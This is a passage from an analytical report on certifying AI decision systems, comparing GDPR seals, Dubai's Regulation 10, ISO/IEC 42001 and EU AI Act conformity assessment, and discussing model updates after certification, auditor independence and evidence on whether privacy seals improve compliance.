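But the listed methods for this criterion don't include a test of the model. Suppose some wards record every minor fall and others record only injuries. A model trained on this data might learn which wards keep careful records and rate their patients as high-risk. The hospital's purpose would still be "to predict falls", every document would be in order, and the officer might not know about the problem. To find it, an assessor would have to trace the training label, as in the audit of the American health-cost algorithm, or examine the model's predictions ward by ward.

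The programme provides for a technical inspection when assessors check who receives the data. Its example is a scan for website cookies, and the catalogue's introduction refers to processing "on websites", so this part seems to come from an earlier scheme. An inspection of a hospital's prediction system would need to cover its databases, interfaces and logs.

### Management systems and products

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A certificate covers the management system, which includes policies, responsibilities and procedures, rather than individual models. Ali reports in *GDRFA Dubai becomes first UAE entity to secure AI governance certification* that Dubai's immigration authority received a certificate from the British Standards Institution, with accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council. The certificate shows that the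 authority has a recognised way of managing AI, but a visa applicant can't learn from it what any particular system is optimising.

The standard addresses purpose indirectly, through a control that organisations use AI systems for their intended uses. An auditor might therefore ask the bank how it would notice an agent departing from its documentation. The bank could answer well by describing a sound procedure, even if no one had yet applied it to the arrears system.

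Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act does concern a particular product. At the end of it, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. For most uses listed in Annex III, including creditworthiness, the provider carries out the assessment itself. No outside body takes part, so this is not certification in the sense used here. (Malik's comparison presents the high-risk requirements as already in force, but the 2026 amendments postponed them.)

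Unlike most of these schemes, the Act requires tests of behaviour. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider must test whether the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, using measures and thresholds fixed in advance. These tests would catch a system that performed its task unreliably.

It might not catch the fault in the bank's arrears system. The supplier could measure the share of plans that customers keep, set the threshold at 80 per cent and report a score of 90. The test would be honest, but the system would still favour customers who need no help. An independent reviewer would have to check the choice of measure as well as the result, but in a case like this the Act leaves both checks to the provider.

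| Scheme | What it covers | Main documents | Tests of behaviour | Checks after the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 10, DIFC | One system used for high-risk processing | AI register, notices, explanations | Regulation 10 specifies none; the separate Accelerator offers testing | A system needs accountability mechanisms, which may include regular monitoring or outside audits |
| GDPR seals such as Europrivacy and BC 5701 | Processing operations | Evidence on each criterion, including purpose limitation | The GDPR does not prescribe any; the scheme's criteria decide | Periodic review; renewal after at most three years |
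| Pohle and colleagues (not an approved seal) | Training and use of prediction models in health care | List of purposes and sub-purposes, reasons for them, records of changes | None listed under the purpose criterion | Notice of changes to the documents; random sample after one year |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Policies, risk and impact assessments, list of controls | None prescribed for each system | Regular audits of the management system |
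| AI Act conformity assessment | One high-risk system | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity | Required, against measures the provider chooses | Monitoring by the provider; new assessment after a substantial modification |

### Updates after the award

A certifier examines a system at one point in time, but suppliers often change their models. If the bank's supplier released an update every month, a three-year certificate would span 36 updates. An assessor who returned after a year to take a sample would find a model 12 updates newer than the one certified.

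The experiments on inherited goal drift suggest that testing a replacement model on fresh cases doesn't show how it will treat cases already open. Changing the agent's instructions, memory or tools can have effects similar to those of replacing its model.

Pohle and colleagues deal with part of this problem through the contract between applicant and certifier, which obliges the applicant to report all changes to the documentation. Each old version must carry a number, a date and the name of whoever updated it. This works when a technical change leads to a change in the documents. But if a supplier updates a model without changing the product name, the bank might have nothing to report.

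The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exception avoids repeated reassessments, but it also means that a provider could document in advance that its system would adjust to customers' behaviour, then let it learn for years without a new assessment. The provider would still have to monitor the system, but it could miss problems if it monitored the wrong thing.

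A certificate would be more informative if it named the model version, instructions, data sources and tools that the certifier examined. The bank could then rerun a fixed set of test cases after every change, as the Spanish regulator recommends, and report any changed results to the certifier. It might also suspend the certificate after a major change until the certifier had examined it. This would cost more and slow improvements, but otherwise customers may rely on a certificate for a version of the system that is no longer in use.

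### Auditors paid by applicants

Applicants usually choose and pay their certifier, so a certifier known for refusing certificates may lose business to a more lenient one. Accreditation is meant to prevent this. For example, the Irish data-protection authority (DPC) has requirements on certifiers' impartiality and on how organisations may use seals and marks.

In Dubai's small market, Middle East Privacy supplies outsourced Autonomous Systems Officers and is also an accredited certifier, according to Malik, whose company works with it. Malik doesn't say that the firm does both jobs for the same client. If it did, the officer's colleagues would be judging the officer's work, partly on the basis of the officer's own monitoring records. Regulators should forbid firms from doing both jobs for the same client.

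ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard to ISO/IEC 42001, gives certifiers more detailed rules. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, sets out some of them. A certifier may teach public courses on AI management only if it gives generic, publicly available information. It may visit a client before the audit only to determine the scope and whether the client is ready, so it can't use the visit to coach the client privately and then certify the result.

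These rules don't bind certifiers under Regulation 10, but they are a sensible comparison. White Label Consultancy joined Pinsent Masons in a public webinar on managing the certification process. ISO/IEC 42006 would allow this as long as the advice was generic.

A field experiment published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and colleagues suggests that changing who pays auditors can greatly affect what they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

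The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a system's purpose. Still, a regulator could copy the design for automated decision systems by charging applicants a standard fee, choosing the certifier at random and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

### Does certification improve compliance?

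No study seems to have measured whether organisations with a GDPR certificate break data-protection law less often than similar organisations without one. Regulation 10 certification is even newer, and no public list of certified systems exists for researchers to study.

An older American example is discouraging. In 2011 the economist Benjamin Edelman reported that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without one. He attributed this to lax checks, which made the seal most attractive to websites that had trouble winning trust in other ways. In 2014 the United States Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases. The company settled and paid $200,000.

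Edelman's result shows which websites obtained a voluntary seal, not whether getting it changed their behaviour. The same selection could affect voluntary GDPR certificates. It should matter less for high-risk processing in Dubai, where certification is mandatory, although organisations could still look for the least demanding certifier.

The details of a scheme seem to matter. In Edelman's study, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements appeared to have some positive value, though limited. Dubai's Commissioner could allow a similar comparison by publishing how many applications each certifier refuses and how many certified systems later lead to upheld complaints.
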